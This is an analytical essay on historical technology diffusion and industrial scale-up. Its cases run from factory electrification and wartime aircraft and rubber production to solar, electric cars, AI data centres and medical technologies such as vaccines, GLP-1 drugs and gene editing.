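Many factory owners first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with one large motor and keeping the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the work almost unchanged. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then spread over a single storey, with machines placed in the order of the work, and workers could stop one machine without stopping the rest. Removing the overhead shafts also made room for cranes and improved the light.

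David attributed the delay partly to existing factories, which were worth keeping while they still ran at a profit, even if new electric ones would have been better. Growing industries switched sooner because they were putting up new buildings anyway. Electricity from central power stations also had to become cheap, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design around it. David calculated that growth in electric motor capacity could account for about half of the speed-up in factory productivity in the 1920s.

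If the motors followed a logistic curve towards full use, going from 5% to 50% in twenty years implies a spread time of about 30 years. They had already taken about seventeen years after Edison's power station to reach 5%. Comin and Hobijn's US lag for electricity is 20 years, which puts its arrival at about 1902, near the start of the steep part of the factory curve.

The case is good evidence that buildings and work habits can slow a useful technology, but it doesn't show that every new machine takes forty years to spread. A robot that fits into an existing workstation would require far less rebuilding than unit motors did, but one that needs a new kind of factory would be slowed in much the same way as electricity was, unless most production moved into new buildings.

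### Is diffusion speeding up?

Newer technologies have reached the average country sooner after invention. In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, the average lag is 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. The trend is about the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers or the growth of world trade after the Second World War. Fink and colleagues find that lags have shrunk much faster for inventions since 1990, by 5.7% for each later year of invention, compared with 0.9% for earlier inventions.

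Part of this trend arises because Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003. The longest lag they could measure was therefore 20 years for the internet, which they date to 1983, but more than 200 years for the steamship. Countries that had not yet adopted a recent technology have no curve to measure and are left out of its average, so the newest technologies look faster than they will prove to be.

The speed-up since 1990 has weaker support. It rests entirely on the second, third and fourth generations of mobile network, and Fink and colleagues could use only 98 of their 251 estimates for these networks. Only 12 of the usable lags come from advanced economies. Later generations could also use many of the masts and sites built for earlier ones. The paper's abstract gives a lag of 15 years for technologies since 2000, but its main table has only two technologies from those years, with average lags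 of 7 and 2 years.

Dividing the technologies in the WIPO table into groups gives a less dramatic picture:

| Group | Technologies | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam transport | Ships, rail freight, passenger railways | 91 years |
| Electricity and motor transport, 1882–1903 | Electricity, cars, trucks, air freight, passenger aviation | 39 years |
| Heavy equipment and vehicles since 1950 | Oxygen steelmaking, solar power, electric cars, wind power | 33 years |
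| Computing and communications since 1973 | Personal computers, mobile phones, internet, three generations of mobile network | 9 years |

Lags for large physical technologies fell by more than half between the age of steam and the age of the car. Since then they have fallen much less, if at all. The third group has only four technologies, so its six-year difference could easily be chance. Most of the apparent acceleration in recent decades comes from computing and communications.

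Software can spread fastest because its users often have the equipment already. Fink and colleagues note that ChatGPT had roughly 500 million monthly users by mid-2023, less than a year after its release. People used it through phones, computers and networks that companies had spent decades building.

Cheap consumer goods could also spread quickly long before the internet. The share of American homes with a television rose from 9% in 1950 to 87% in 1960. A household could buy a set in an afternoon and plug it into an existing electricity supply. The rapid spread of smartphones is therefore weak evidence that power grids or factories now spread faster than they used to.

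Much of the improvement also came from poorer countries catching up. Comin and Mestieri estimate that for each year later a technology was invented, its lag is 1.06% shorter outside the West but only 0.76% shorter within it. At the Western rate, a technology invented 91 years later has half the lag. Comin and colleagues also find that countries have converged three times as fast in their use of technologies developed since 1925 as in their use of older ones. This catching up spreads a technology across the world sooner, but the first countries to adopt it may still take just as long.

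If the trends for rich countries continued, a technology invented in 2026 would reach a typical rich country in about 8 years by Comin and Mestieri's estimates, or about 10 by WIPO's. It would therefore arrive between 2034 and 2036, and would still have to spread within the country. This extrapolation is rough, because the year of invention explains only about a quarter of the variation in how long technologies take to reach Western countries, and WIPO's trend lines imply that anything invented after about 1980 reaches developing countries sooner than rich ones. A technology that has already finished its formative phase could spread much sooner, so the candidates for wide use by 2030 are mostly machines that already exist.

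## What are the fastest industrial scale-ups on record?

The fastest large increases in output on record came when governments suddenly needed a product for war. As the United States mobilized for the Second World War, its tank output grew more than fourfold a year on average. In peacetime, the fastest-growing physical technologies have usually taken one to two years to double.

### Growth after a demand shock

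*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026, for Epoch AI) compared annual multipliers before and after six demand shocks, which are sudden large rises in the need for a product. The last two columns of the table follow from the paper's figures.

| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Ratio | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
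| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks raise the annual multiplier by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.2, and they use this range to project robot output. Four of their six cases fall within it, but rubber's factor is more than twice the top of the range and the factor for drones is below the bottom. Their summary limits the range to "the most comparable cases", but they later apply it to the whole table. They also chose cases in which a shock had forced a rapid rise in output, so the table can't show how often a shock fails to produce one.

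The drone figure looks too low for the first-person-view drones it is meant to cover, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The same report describes their output climbing from artisan workshops to more than 2 million a year. At a multiplier of 1.32 a year, makers would have needed to produce about 870,000 drones three years earlier, which is well beyond workshop scale. The figure is much closer to the growth of all drones, which the report estimates double every 33 months.

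The ratio can also be misleading. It is the same for American tanks and artillery shells, but tank output grew far faster because it was already rising quickly before the shock. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how fast a product was growing before the shock and how large the shock might be.

Only American tank and synthetic rubber production grew more than threefold a year, which is the early growth rate of a technology with a four-year spread time. Robot output in AI 2027 would have to grow nearly fivefold a year for two years, slightly faster than anything in the table.

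### American aircraft

In 1938 American companies built fewer than 4,000 planes, civilian and military, and still built them largely by hand. The official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II* credits much of the early expansion to Britain and France, which began placing large orders that year. It estimates that their money brought the peak of American production forward by as much as a year. Factory floor space for airframes, engines and propellers grew from 9.5 million square feet in January 1939 to 25.5 million two years later.

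In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year, but a dispute over profits then nearly stopped orders. Congress had cut the profit limit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8% of cost, and manufacturers refused to sign. In August, seven weeks after Congress had voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33. Congress settled the dispute in October by taxing excess profits instead and letting companies write off new factories over five years. Even so, the government provided 89% of the $3.84 billion that went into aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945.

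New aircraft factories were slow to reach full production. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the combat-plane factories authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane, and none would reach full production before 1943. Production in the first year of the war relied on older plants, many with new extensions. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, a new assembly plant took an average of 31 months from the start of construction to full operation, including 18 months to the first acceptable plane. Expanding a working plant took about 21 months. Converting a car-engine factory took about 23 months, as long as building a new engine plant, because toolmakers needed that long to produce the special machinery.

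Carmakers did less of the final assembly of aircraft than popular accounts suggest. Their factories generally lacked the space and clearance to assemble large planes, so they mostly made engines and parts. They built more than half of the engines, but Ford and a division of General Motors were the only companies outside the aircraft industry that assembled many complete aircraft. Twelve enlarged prewar aircraft plants produced more than half of the total airframe weight between 1940 and 1944.

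Carmakers had also underestimated how many of their machine tools they could convert. They had said that only 10% or 15% would be useful for making munitions, but by June 1942 they were using 66% for war work. Ford still found it hard to mass-produce bombers. It broke ground at Willow Run, Michigan, in April 1941 and delivered its first bomber in September 1942. A year later, Army officials were so worried about delays that they suggested the government take over the plant's management. Willow Run reached its peak of 428 bombers a month in August 1944, 40 months after construction began.

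Across the industry, output of military airframes, measured by weight, rose about 41-fold between 1940 and 1944, doubling roughly every nine months. To make room for war production, the US government halted production of passenger cars and light trucks after January 1942. This freed the factories and materials of an industry that had used 18% of the country's steel and half of its rubber in 1939. The rush was also wasteful. One new plant in New Orleans cost more than $23 million and produced two cargo planes before the war ended. Engineers kept changing designs while the factories were running, so workers at separate centres had to modify finished planes. These modifications took between a quarter and half of all the labour that went into military aircraft.

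The average of 31 months would shrink to about six at the fivefold speed-up that AI 2027 assumes. Better planning might have avoided the lost summer of 1940 and some of the trouble at Willow Run. It would have helped the engine plants less, because they had to wait for other factories to make their machinery.

### American synthetic rubber

Synthetic rubber grew faster than aircraft, partly because American output started near zero. The chemistry was already familiar, and Solo's *Synthetic Rubber* (1959) traces it to a Russian chemist who found a cheap way to make butadiene, the main ingredient, before the First World War. German chemists later combined butadiene with styrene to make Buna S, and by 1938 they had made considerable progress in using it for tyres. Standard Oil of New Jersey acquired the American rights through agreements with the German chemical company IG Farben, but nobody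 in the United States had yet made butadiene in bulk.

*The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025) describes three years of delay. Standard Oil began discussing synthetic rubber with military planners in January 1939. In November 1940, government advisers proposed plants with a capacity of 100,000 long tons a year (a long ton is 2,240 pounds). Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's main lending agency, thought the danger to imports was exaggerated and cancelled the programme three months later. He accepted a smaller one in May 1941, but nobody had started building a butadiene plant before Pearl Harbor. Japan then cut off almost all of the country's natural rubber, and between January and April 1942 officials doubled the synthetic target from 400,000 to 800,000 long tons a year.

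The programme made its first rubber in May 1942, according to Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph*, but the first large butadiene plant didn't open until early 1943. Production of the main tyre rubber was under 4,000 long tons in 1942, about 182,000 in 1943 and 670,000 in 1944. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) gives 756,000 for 1945. Output therefore multiplied by nearly 50 in 1943, 3.7 in 1944 and 1.1 in 1945. An average annual multiplier such as 4.65 depends heavily on the years it covers, so rubber is a poor guide to how fast an established industry can grow.

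The programme made butadiene from both alcohol and petroleum, and the alcohol plants delivered first. They were relatively easy to engineer and could draw on grain surpluses, and the government had ordered whiskey distillers to turn 60% of their capacity over to industrial alcohol. All three alcohol plants opened in 1943 and exceeded their rated capacity. The petroleum process, which Standard Oil preferred, was untested at scale. The three largest petroleum plants opened only in 1944 and ran below capacity. By the end of June 1944, the alcohol plants had produced about three-quarters of the butadiene. Field argues that the country should have relied on alcohol from the start, although petroleum was the cheaper raw material in the long run.

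At Institute, West Virginia, nearly 7,000 people worked 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, and finished the rubber-making units in seven months. The government spent about $700 million on 51 plants and about $2 million a day on running them. The plants also used pumps, valves and stainless steel that other war programmes needed. Drivers had to accept petrol rationing and a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit to save their tyres.

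As synthetic rubber became plentiful, other shortages held back the production of finished goods. Most products still needed some natural rubber, and aeroplane tyres had to be made entirely of it. Blends took longer to process and needed up to a third more labour, and a lack of milling capacity limited the output of rubber goods from January to August 1944. Field calculates that the government could have spent about $780 million to buy and store enough natural rubber in advance to replace all the wartime synthetic rubber. He also argues that the shortage made it nearly impossible to invade France in 1943. The official in charge of the rubber programme said in 1945 that no military operation had been delayed for lack of rubber equipment, but Field doubts this.

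### Solar panels, batteries and electric cars

Solar power has had the longest run of fast growth in peacetime. World output rose from about 4 terawatt-hours (4 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2005 to 100 in 2012, doubling every 18 months. Since then, it has doubled roughly every three years. Solar panels supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024 and nearly 9% in the first half of 2025.

By 2005, engineers had been improving silicon solar cells for half a century. In 2000, Germany had guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years, which gave manufacturers a dependable market. Chinese companies then built factories on a much larger scale, and panel prices fell by about 90% in the 2010s.

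Wagenvoort expects this growth to continue. His median forecast for 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than in nearly all the scenarios reviewed by the UN's climate panel. That would be 38 times the 2024 level, an average of one doubling every five years.

Lithium-ion batteries also had a long history before they scaled up rapidly. Sony began selling them in 1991, and makers of camcorders, laptops and phones paid for two decades of improvement before carmakers bought them in large numbers. Demand for electric-car batteries rose about sixfold between 2020 and 2024, doubling every 19 months. Grid batteries grew faster from a smaller base. Yearly additions rose from about 5 gigawatts in 2020 to about 70 in 2024, doubling every 13 months.

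Carmakers sold about 120,000 electric cars worldwide in 2012, 10 million in 2022 and more than 20 million in 2025. Sales doubled about every 19 months in the first ten years, then took about three years to double again. Around a quarter of new cars are now electric, counting plug-in hybrids, but at the end of 2024 only about 4% of the cars on the road were electric.

Norway shows how fast a rich country can switch to electric cars with strong government support. It exempted them from heavy purchase taxes, and fully electric cars rose from about 12% of new sales in 2014 to 89% in 2024, a spread time for sales of close to ten years. They still made up just over a quarter of the cars in use in 2024.

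### France's nuclear programme

France switched its electricity supply to nuclear power faster than any other large country has. In March 1974, a few months after the oil price shock, the government decided to build reactors as quickly as it could. Nuclear output rose from about 18 terawatt-hours in 1977 to 224 in 1985, doubling roughly every 2.2 years. Reactors supplied about 8% of French electricity when the plan began, about 24% in 1980 and about 65% in 1985.

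The government could move quickly because, after building reactors of French design in the 1950s and 1960s, it adopted an American type that was already in commercial use. A French company built these reactors under licence, repeating the same design many times. The state-owned utility, Électricité de France, ordered them and supplied electricity to almost the whole country.

The first reactors ordered under the 1974 plan took about six years to produce electricity. The growth of the late 1970s came from reactors ordered before the plan, so even this programme could hardly have supplied a fifth of the country's electricity within four years of the decision to build.

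### AI data centres

The growth rate of AI data centres depends heavily on the measure used. Nvidia, which makes most of the specialised chips, sold about $15 billion of data-centre products in the year to January 2023 and $115 billion in the year to January 2025. Its data-centre revenue doubled every eight months, faster than wartime aircraft output did, though some of the rise came from higher prices per chip. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta raised their combined capital spending from about $150 billion in 2023 to more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly to build and equip data centres. Their spending doubled about every 17 months, and they planned another large increase for 2026.

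Electricity use is a better measure of the physical scale. All data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Their use had grown by about 12% a year since 2017, fast enough to double every six years. Use by AI data centres has grown much faster, but from a small share of the total.

Individual sites can be set up very quickly. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. It used an empty appliance factory, and it brought in mobile gas turbines because the grid couldn't supply enough power in time.

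As more companies tried to build at this pace, they ran into shortages. Developers in some regions wait several years for a grid connection. Some want to generate their own power, but makers of large gas turbines are booked up for years, and large transformers can take two years or more to arrive. Memory chips also ran short in late 2025. Manufacturers had moved production towards the high-bandwidth memory used with AI chips, so prices rose sharply for the ordinary memory in phones and computers. The shortage continued into 2026 because a new memory factory takes several years to build and equip.

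These shortages resemble those of the rubber programme, where more synthetic rubber was of limited use without milling machines and natural rubber. In both cases, buyers could expand production of what they wanted much faster than suppliers could expand production of the other goods needed to use it.

### What the fast cases have in common

The table shows the time from first commercial or practical use to the start of fast growth. Each doubling time is an average over the years in brackets.

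| Case | First use | Years to fast growth | Doubling time during fast growth | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft | 1909 | 31 | 9 months (1940–44) | More than the forces could use by 1944 |
| US synthetic rubber | German tyres by 1938 | 4 | 3 months, from near zero (1942–44) | About 70% of US rubber by 1945 |
| Solar power | 1991, on the German grid | 14 | 18 months (2005–12) | Nearly 9% of world electricity in early 2025 |
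| Grid batteries | 1991, lithium-ion cells in electronics | 29 | 13 months (2020–24) | Under 2% of world generating capacity in 2024 |
| Electric cars | About 2010, for modern models | 2 | 19 months (2012–22) | A quarter of new cars in 2025, about 4% of cars on the road in 2024 |
| French nuclear power | 1958, in the United States | 19 | 2.2 years (1977–85) | 65% of French electricity in 1985 |
| AI data centres | About 2012 | 11 | 17 months by spending (2023–25) | 1.5% of world electricity in 2024, for all data centres |

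Every case began its fast growth with a design that already worked. The gap between the working design and fast growth appears to be only two years for electric cars because the count starts with modern models, whose batteries had been on sale for about two decades. The shortest gap that doesn't depend on where the count starts is four years, for synthetic rubber, and only the part of that programme that used an untested process ran late.

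Existing factories and suppliers helped in every case too, from whiskey distilleries to the electronics companies that had learned to make batteries. Most expansions had a buyer who was almost certain to pay. In wartime this was the government, and in France it was a state utility. Solar companies relied on guaranteed electricity prices. AI companies have no such government guarantee, but the largest could pay for much of the construction with profits from their other businesses.

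None of the peacetime technologies has yet reached transformative scale, which means doing more than 20% of the world's work in its field. Electric cars have passed 20% of new car sales but are far below 20% of cars on the road. Nuclear power passed 20% of electricity generation in France but never worldwide.

None of the seven cases began with a newly invented technology, but two cases from the Second World War came close. In February 1940, British physicists first ran the cavity magnetron, a device that made compact and accurate radar possible. By the end of the war, the American company Raytheon was making about 2,600 a day. But magnetrons are small, and companies that made radio valves already had most of the skills and equipment needed to produce them.

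The other is the nuclear reactor. Engineers started a full-size one at Hanford, Washington, less than two years after Fermi's experimental pile first ran. It was one of a few reactors the government built, at enormous cost, to make material for bombs. France's rapid expansion of nuclear electricity began more than thirty years later. Pandemic vaccines are the strongest recent example of a new product reaching mass use quickly, but they too drew on years of earlier research and existing drug factories.

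## How fast have biological technologies spread once they worked?

Biological technologies have spread at very different speeds. Covid-19 vaccines reached half of the world's people within a year of the first approval, while smallpox vaccine took about 180 years to eradicate smallpox. In the table, "discovery" is the finding or method the product most directly depended on, and choosing an earlier one would often move the date back by decades. "Wide use" is roughly when the technology covered half of the suitable land or patients, though the dates for penicillin and smallpox vaccine are looser judgments.

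| Technology | Discovery | First sale or approval | Wide use | Main limit on its spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 1908 | 1920s | 1938 in Iowa, early 1940s across the US | Breeding for each region |
| High-yield wheat | 1935, a dwarf Japanese variety | 1962, Mexico | 1970s in India | Water and fertiliser |
| High-yield rice | 1962, the key cross | 1966 | 1980s in much of Asia | Water, fertiliser and local breeding |
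| Genetically modified crops | 1983 | 1994 | 2000 for US soybeans | Consent |
| Penicillin | 1928 | 1941, first patients | 1945 in the US | Factory yields |
| Smallpox vaccine | 1796 | About 1800 | 1800s in Europe, 1970s worldwide | Delivery |
| Polio vaccine | 1949, virus grown in ordinary tissue | 1955 | Late 1950s in the US, late 1980s worldwide | Delivery and consent |
| HIV drugs | 1983, the virus | 1987, or 1996 for effective combinations | Late 1990s in rich countries, about 2016 worldwide | Price and clinics |
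| Covid-19 vaccines | January 2020, the virus's genome | December 2020 | Late 2021 | Doses, then delivery |
| GLP-1 weight-loss drugs | 1980s | 2005 for diabetes, 2014 for obesity | Not yet | Factories, then price |
| Gene-editing therapy | 2012 | 2023 | Not yet | Months of hospital care per patient |

### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn comes from crossing inbred lines, which breeders make by fertilising corn plants with their own pollen for four or more years and discarding the poor ones. The resulting plants are uniform but feeble. Crossing two unrelated lines restores their vigour, and a few crosses yield more than ordinary corn. The American geneticist George Shull proposed the idea in 1908, but the seed had to grow on one of the feeble parents, so it was expensive and often the wrong size for planting machines. In 1918 Donald Jones suggested crossing two hybrids, so that vigorous plants would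 bear the seed. Breeders then took until the early 1930s to produce hybrids good enough for large sales.

In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in 31 states. The table shows seven of these states, with spread times calculated from the slopes of their curves.

| State | Year hybrids reached 10% of their final share | Slope (k) | Spread time | Final share of corn land |
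|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 years | 100% |
| Illinois | 1936 | 0.79 | 5.6 years | 100% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 9.8 years | 94% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 years | 80% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 8.0 years | 78% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 8.6 years | 80% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 years | 80% |

In Iowa, hybrid corn's share of corn acreage rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. A farm technology can therefore spread across a state in little more than four years, although 28 years had already passed since Shull's proposal.

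Alabama's farmers started twelve years after Iowa's mainly because they had no suitable hybrids to plant. Jones had invented a breeding method that breeders had to apply separately in each region to suit the local growing season, insects and diseases. Hybrids therefore spread faster from east to west than from north to south, because places at the same latitude have similar growing seasons. Few good hybrids for the South existed until the mid-1940s.

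Even after southern farmers could buy good hybrid seed, they adopted it about half as fast as Iowa's farmers. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, attributes most of this difference to profit. Hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere. A 15% gain adds 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yields 50 bushels, but only 3 on land that yields 20. Farmers with more to gain switched sooner, and almost none of them risked their whole crop on the first try.

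Seed companies followed profit too, entering the areas with the most corn first. In the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, salesmen sold almost 90% of the seed by visiting individual farms. These visits cost too much in the South, where farms were small and scattered, so farmers there had to buy seed at a shop.

Profit and poverty are hard to separate in these data, as Griliches admits, because poor farmers usually had poor corn land. His best evidence for profit comes from the western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers were not especially poor but had low, unreliable yields and also switched slowly. Other historians have credited the droughts of the 1930s, which gave farmers a reason to want hardier plants. The economists Meyers and Rhode found that between 1928 and 1942 hybrids tolerated heat better than ordinary corn in Iowa, but not in other states. Drought may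 have helped make adoption exceptionally fast in Iowa, but it can't explain the pattern across the country.

### High-yield wheat and rice

The Green Revolution was the spread of high-yield wheat and rice through Asia and Latin America from the 1960s. Traditional varieties grow tall, and a lot of fertiliser makes them so top-heavy that they fall over. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder who worked in Mexico from 1944, crossed local wheat with descendants of a Japanese dwarf variety. The new plants' short, stiff stems could hold up much more grain. He also grew two generations a year by moving seed between two distant sites, which halved the breeding time and produced wheat that could grow at many latitudes.

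Mexico released the first of these dwarf wheats in 1962, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed in 1966. The new varieties covered about a fifth of India's wheat land in the 1967–68 season and just over a third in 1970–71. The country's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Growth was fastest in places such as Punjab, where canals and wells already watered much of the land and farmers could buy fertiliser.

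Rice followed a similar course. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines made the cross that produced the variety IR8 in 1962 and released it in 1966. By about 1980 modern varieties covered around 40% of the rice land in South and South-East Asia. By 2000 improved varieties covered about 80% of Asia's cereal land but only about a quarter of sub-Saharan Africa's. African farmers had less irrigation and fertiliser, and many relied on sorghum, millet or cassava, which breeders had done much less to improve. As with corn in Alabama, much of the delay came from the lack of suitable varieties.

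### Genetically modified crops

Scientists first put a working foreign gene into a plant in 1983. American regulators approved a slow-ripening tomato in 1994, and large-scale planting of genetically modified soybeans, corn and cotton began in 1996. Soybeans that survive a common weedkiller covered 17% of US soybean land in 1997, 68% in 2001 and about 90% in 2006. Farmers in Argentina switched to these soybeans even faster than American farmers did.

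Other governments kept modified crops out. European Union farmers may grow only one, an insect-resistant corn, and more than half of the member states banned even that in 2015, though European livestock still eat large amounts of imported modified soy. Zambia refused modified corn as food aid during a severe food shortage in 2002. Modified crops now cover around 200 million hectares, or about 13% of the world's cropland. After almost thirty years, that is still below the 20% that would count as transformative scale.

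Golden Rice has spread much more slowly. Its inventors announced it in 2000 as a source of vitamin A for poor children. The Philippines approved it for farmers to grow in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

### Penicillin and the older vaccines

Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but he could not purify the substance responsible, penicillin. Scientists at Oxford took up the problem in 1939 and treated their first patient, a policeman, in February 1941. He improved but died after the supply ran out.

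The Oxford team took the mould to the United States that summer. Government scientists in Illinois grew it in corn-steep liquor, a waste product of starch-making, and later found a better strain on a melon. Companies learned to grow the mould throughout large stirred tanks instead of on the surface of shallow dishes. Pfizer, which already knew how to ferment citric acid on a large scale, opened a big penicillin plant in March 1944. American output rose 79-fold, from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944, and then fourfold to about 6,800 billion in 1945. Synthetic rubber output grew similarly over the same period. American pharmacies began general sales of penicillin in March 1945.

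Smallpox vaccine, which at first needed no factory, spread quickly among doctors in Europe. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that infection with cowpox, a mild disease, protected people from smallpox, and doctors across the continent were vaccinating within a few years. Hot countries were harder to reach because the vaccine soon lost its strength there, until a freeze-dried version solved that problem in the 1950s. Many governments also had no way to reach remote villages. In 1967, when smallpox still infected 10 million or more people a year, the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign, in which teams traced outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977, ten years after the campaign began and about 180 years after Jenner's discovery.

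The polio vaccine spread faster because its backers had prepared for success. In 1949 American scientists found they could grow the virus in non-nerve tissue, and Jonas Salk used this method to make a vaccine. A charity paid for a huge trial in 1954 and ordered doses before the results were in. The government licensed the vaccine on the day the results were announced in April 1955. Within weeks, batches from one manufacturer that contained live virus had paralysed children, and the programme stopped for checks. Even so, US polio cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to about 5,500 in 1957.

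Most poor countries did not vaccinate widely against polio until the 1980s, when they built up routine childhood vaccination. Wild polio still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where conflict and distrust keep vaccinators from reaching some children.

### HIV drugs

Researchers identified HIV in 1983. The US approved the first drug against it, AZT, in 1987. Development was quicker because a chemist had already made the compound in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment. The virus soon became resistant to AZT alone. Three-drug combinations arrived in 1996, and US deaths from AIDS fell by almost half the following year.

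In 2000 these combinations cost $10,000 or more per patient per year, far more than the countries with the most patients could afford. The Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a version for $350 in 2001, but even that was too much for most African health services. At the end of 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were on treatment, while more than 4 million needed it. Large donor programmes then began paying for drugs, tests and clinics. By 2024 about 31.6 million people were taking HIV drugs, 77% of everyone with the virus.

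Treatment began to spread widely in poor countries only about seven years after 1996, and it took about twenty years to reach half of all patients worldwide, even though the drugs worked equally well everywhere from the start.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020. The first volunteer received an experimental vaccine in March, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses in 2021, roughly twice the world's yearly output of all vaccines before the pandemic.

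Much of this speed came from earlier work. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines carry messenger RNA, a molecule with instructions for making a viral protein. Scientists first made the technique work in mice in 1990, and later learned to keep the RNA from provoking inflammation and to wrap it in protective fat. Others had learned to stabilise the viral protein while studying a related coronavirus. Two Chinese companies supplied almost half of the first year's doses with an older method, growing the virus and killing it, as Salk had done.

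Governments also paid for factories and doses before they knew which Covid-19 vaccines would work, and companies ran stages of testing in parallel. Rich countries bought most of the early supply, and India halted exports in spring 2021 during its own epidemic. By the end of that year, more than half of the world's people had received a dose, but less than a tenth of people in low-income countries had. As doses became easier to get, vaccination was limited instead by shortages of health workers and cold storage, and by people who did not want the vaccine.

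By the end of June 2021, less than seven months after the first approval, more than a fifth of the world's people had received at least one dose of a Covid vaccine. Covid was causing well over 1% of the world's deaths, so the vaccines had reached transformative scale. HIV drugs took about 14 years, counting from 1996, to reach the same scale.

### GLP-1 weight-loss drugs

GLP-1 is a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite. Researchers identified it in the 1980s, but the body destroys it within minutes, and chemists spent decades developing longer-lasting versions. The first such drug reached diabetes patients in 2005. American regulators approved one for obesity in 2014 and a much more effective one, semaglutide (Wegovy), in 2021.

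The share of US adults taking GLP-1 drugs to lose weight rose from 3% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, nearly doubling each year, according to Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026). The health records in Epic Research's *GLP-1 Use Has More Than Quadrupled Since 2021* imply that GLP-1 prescriptions doubled about every two years. This slower growth is unsurprising because the records include diabetes patients, many of whom were already taking the drugs.

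At first, manufacturers could not meet demand. Semaglutide was on the official US shortage list from 2022 until early 2025, and many patients bought copies that pharmacies had mixed. Cost has since become a larger obstacle. Medicare Part D, the main US drug insurance for older people, normally excludes weight-loss drugs. In July 2026 the government began a temporary programme that offers some of them for $50 a month (HealthDay, *GLP-1 Use Hits Record High As Medicare Opens Access To Weight-Loss Drugs*, 2026).

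Demand is also limited. In a late 2025 survey by the health research organisation KFF, 43% of adults who had a doctor's diagnosis of overweight or obesity and were not taking the drugs said they were interested in them.

Worldwide use is much further behind. HealthDay's *More Than One in Four Adults Eligible for GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* (2026) gives an estimate of about 800 million eligible people aged 25 to 64 in 99 countries. Reaching a fifth of them would take 160 million users, more than five times the number of Americans now taking the drugs for weight loss. The WHO expects fewer than 10% of eligible people to have access by 2030, according to Cebu Daily News' *WHO supports wider use of weight-loss medicines* (2025). The same article links obesity to 3.7 million deaths in 2024, so the drugs would easily meet the disease half of the test for transformative scale, but on the WHO's estimate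 they would still fail the usage half in 2030.

That estimate may prove too low, because it came before the patent on semaglutide expired in India in March 2026. Within two days, at least 16 generic versions went on sale there at prices 70% to 90% lower (Koul, *Semaglutide prices crash up to 90% as 15+ generics launch*, 2026). By October these versions made up about 74% of monthly units sold in India, but doctors said the first rush was cooling (Business Standard, *Semaglutide mkt settles into steady growth six months after patent expiry*, 2026). Manufacturers have yet to register any GLP-1 drug in many poorer countries (*Weight-loss drug boom threatens insulin supply, experts warn*, 2026), so price cuts can't help patients there yet.

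### Gene editing

In 2012 scientists showed that they could program CRISPR-Cas9, a bacterial defence system, to cut DNA at a chosen point. Laboratories around the world adopted the method within a year or two. The first therapy based on it, Casgevy, treats two inherited blood disorders, sickle cell disease and beta thalassaemia. British regulators approved it in November 2023, and American regulators followed in December. That was eleven years after the laboratory demonstration, which is quick for medicine.

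Treatment has been slow. More than half a year after approval, no patient had received the therapy, according to BioSpace's *Vertex, CRISPR Set Lofty Goal for Casgevy Gene Therapy* (2026). Doctors first collect stem cells from the patient's blood, sometimes over several visits. A specialised factory then takes months to edit and test the cells. The patient has chemotherapy to destroy the existing bone marrow, receives the edited cells and spends weeks in hospital. Only certain hospitals can do this, and the US list price is $2.2 million.

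By November 2026, regulators in 39 countries had approved Casgevy, and more than 750 patients had "initiated treatment", according to CRISPR Therapeutics (2026), one of the two companies behind it. That count includes people at the start of the process, so fewer have received edited cells. As a rough check, Casgevy's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $99 million, enough for 45 treatments at the US price, or somewhat more at the lower prices other countries pay. Sales were nearly six times those of a year earlier, but 750 patients is about one in ten thousand of the roughly 8 million people with sickle cell disease, most of whom live in Africa.

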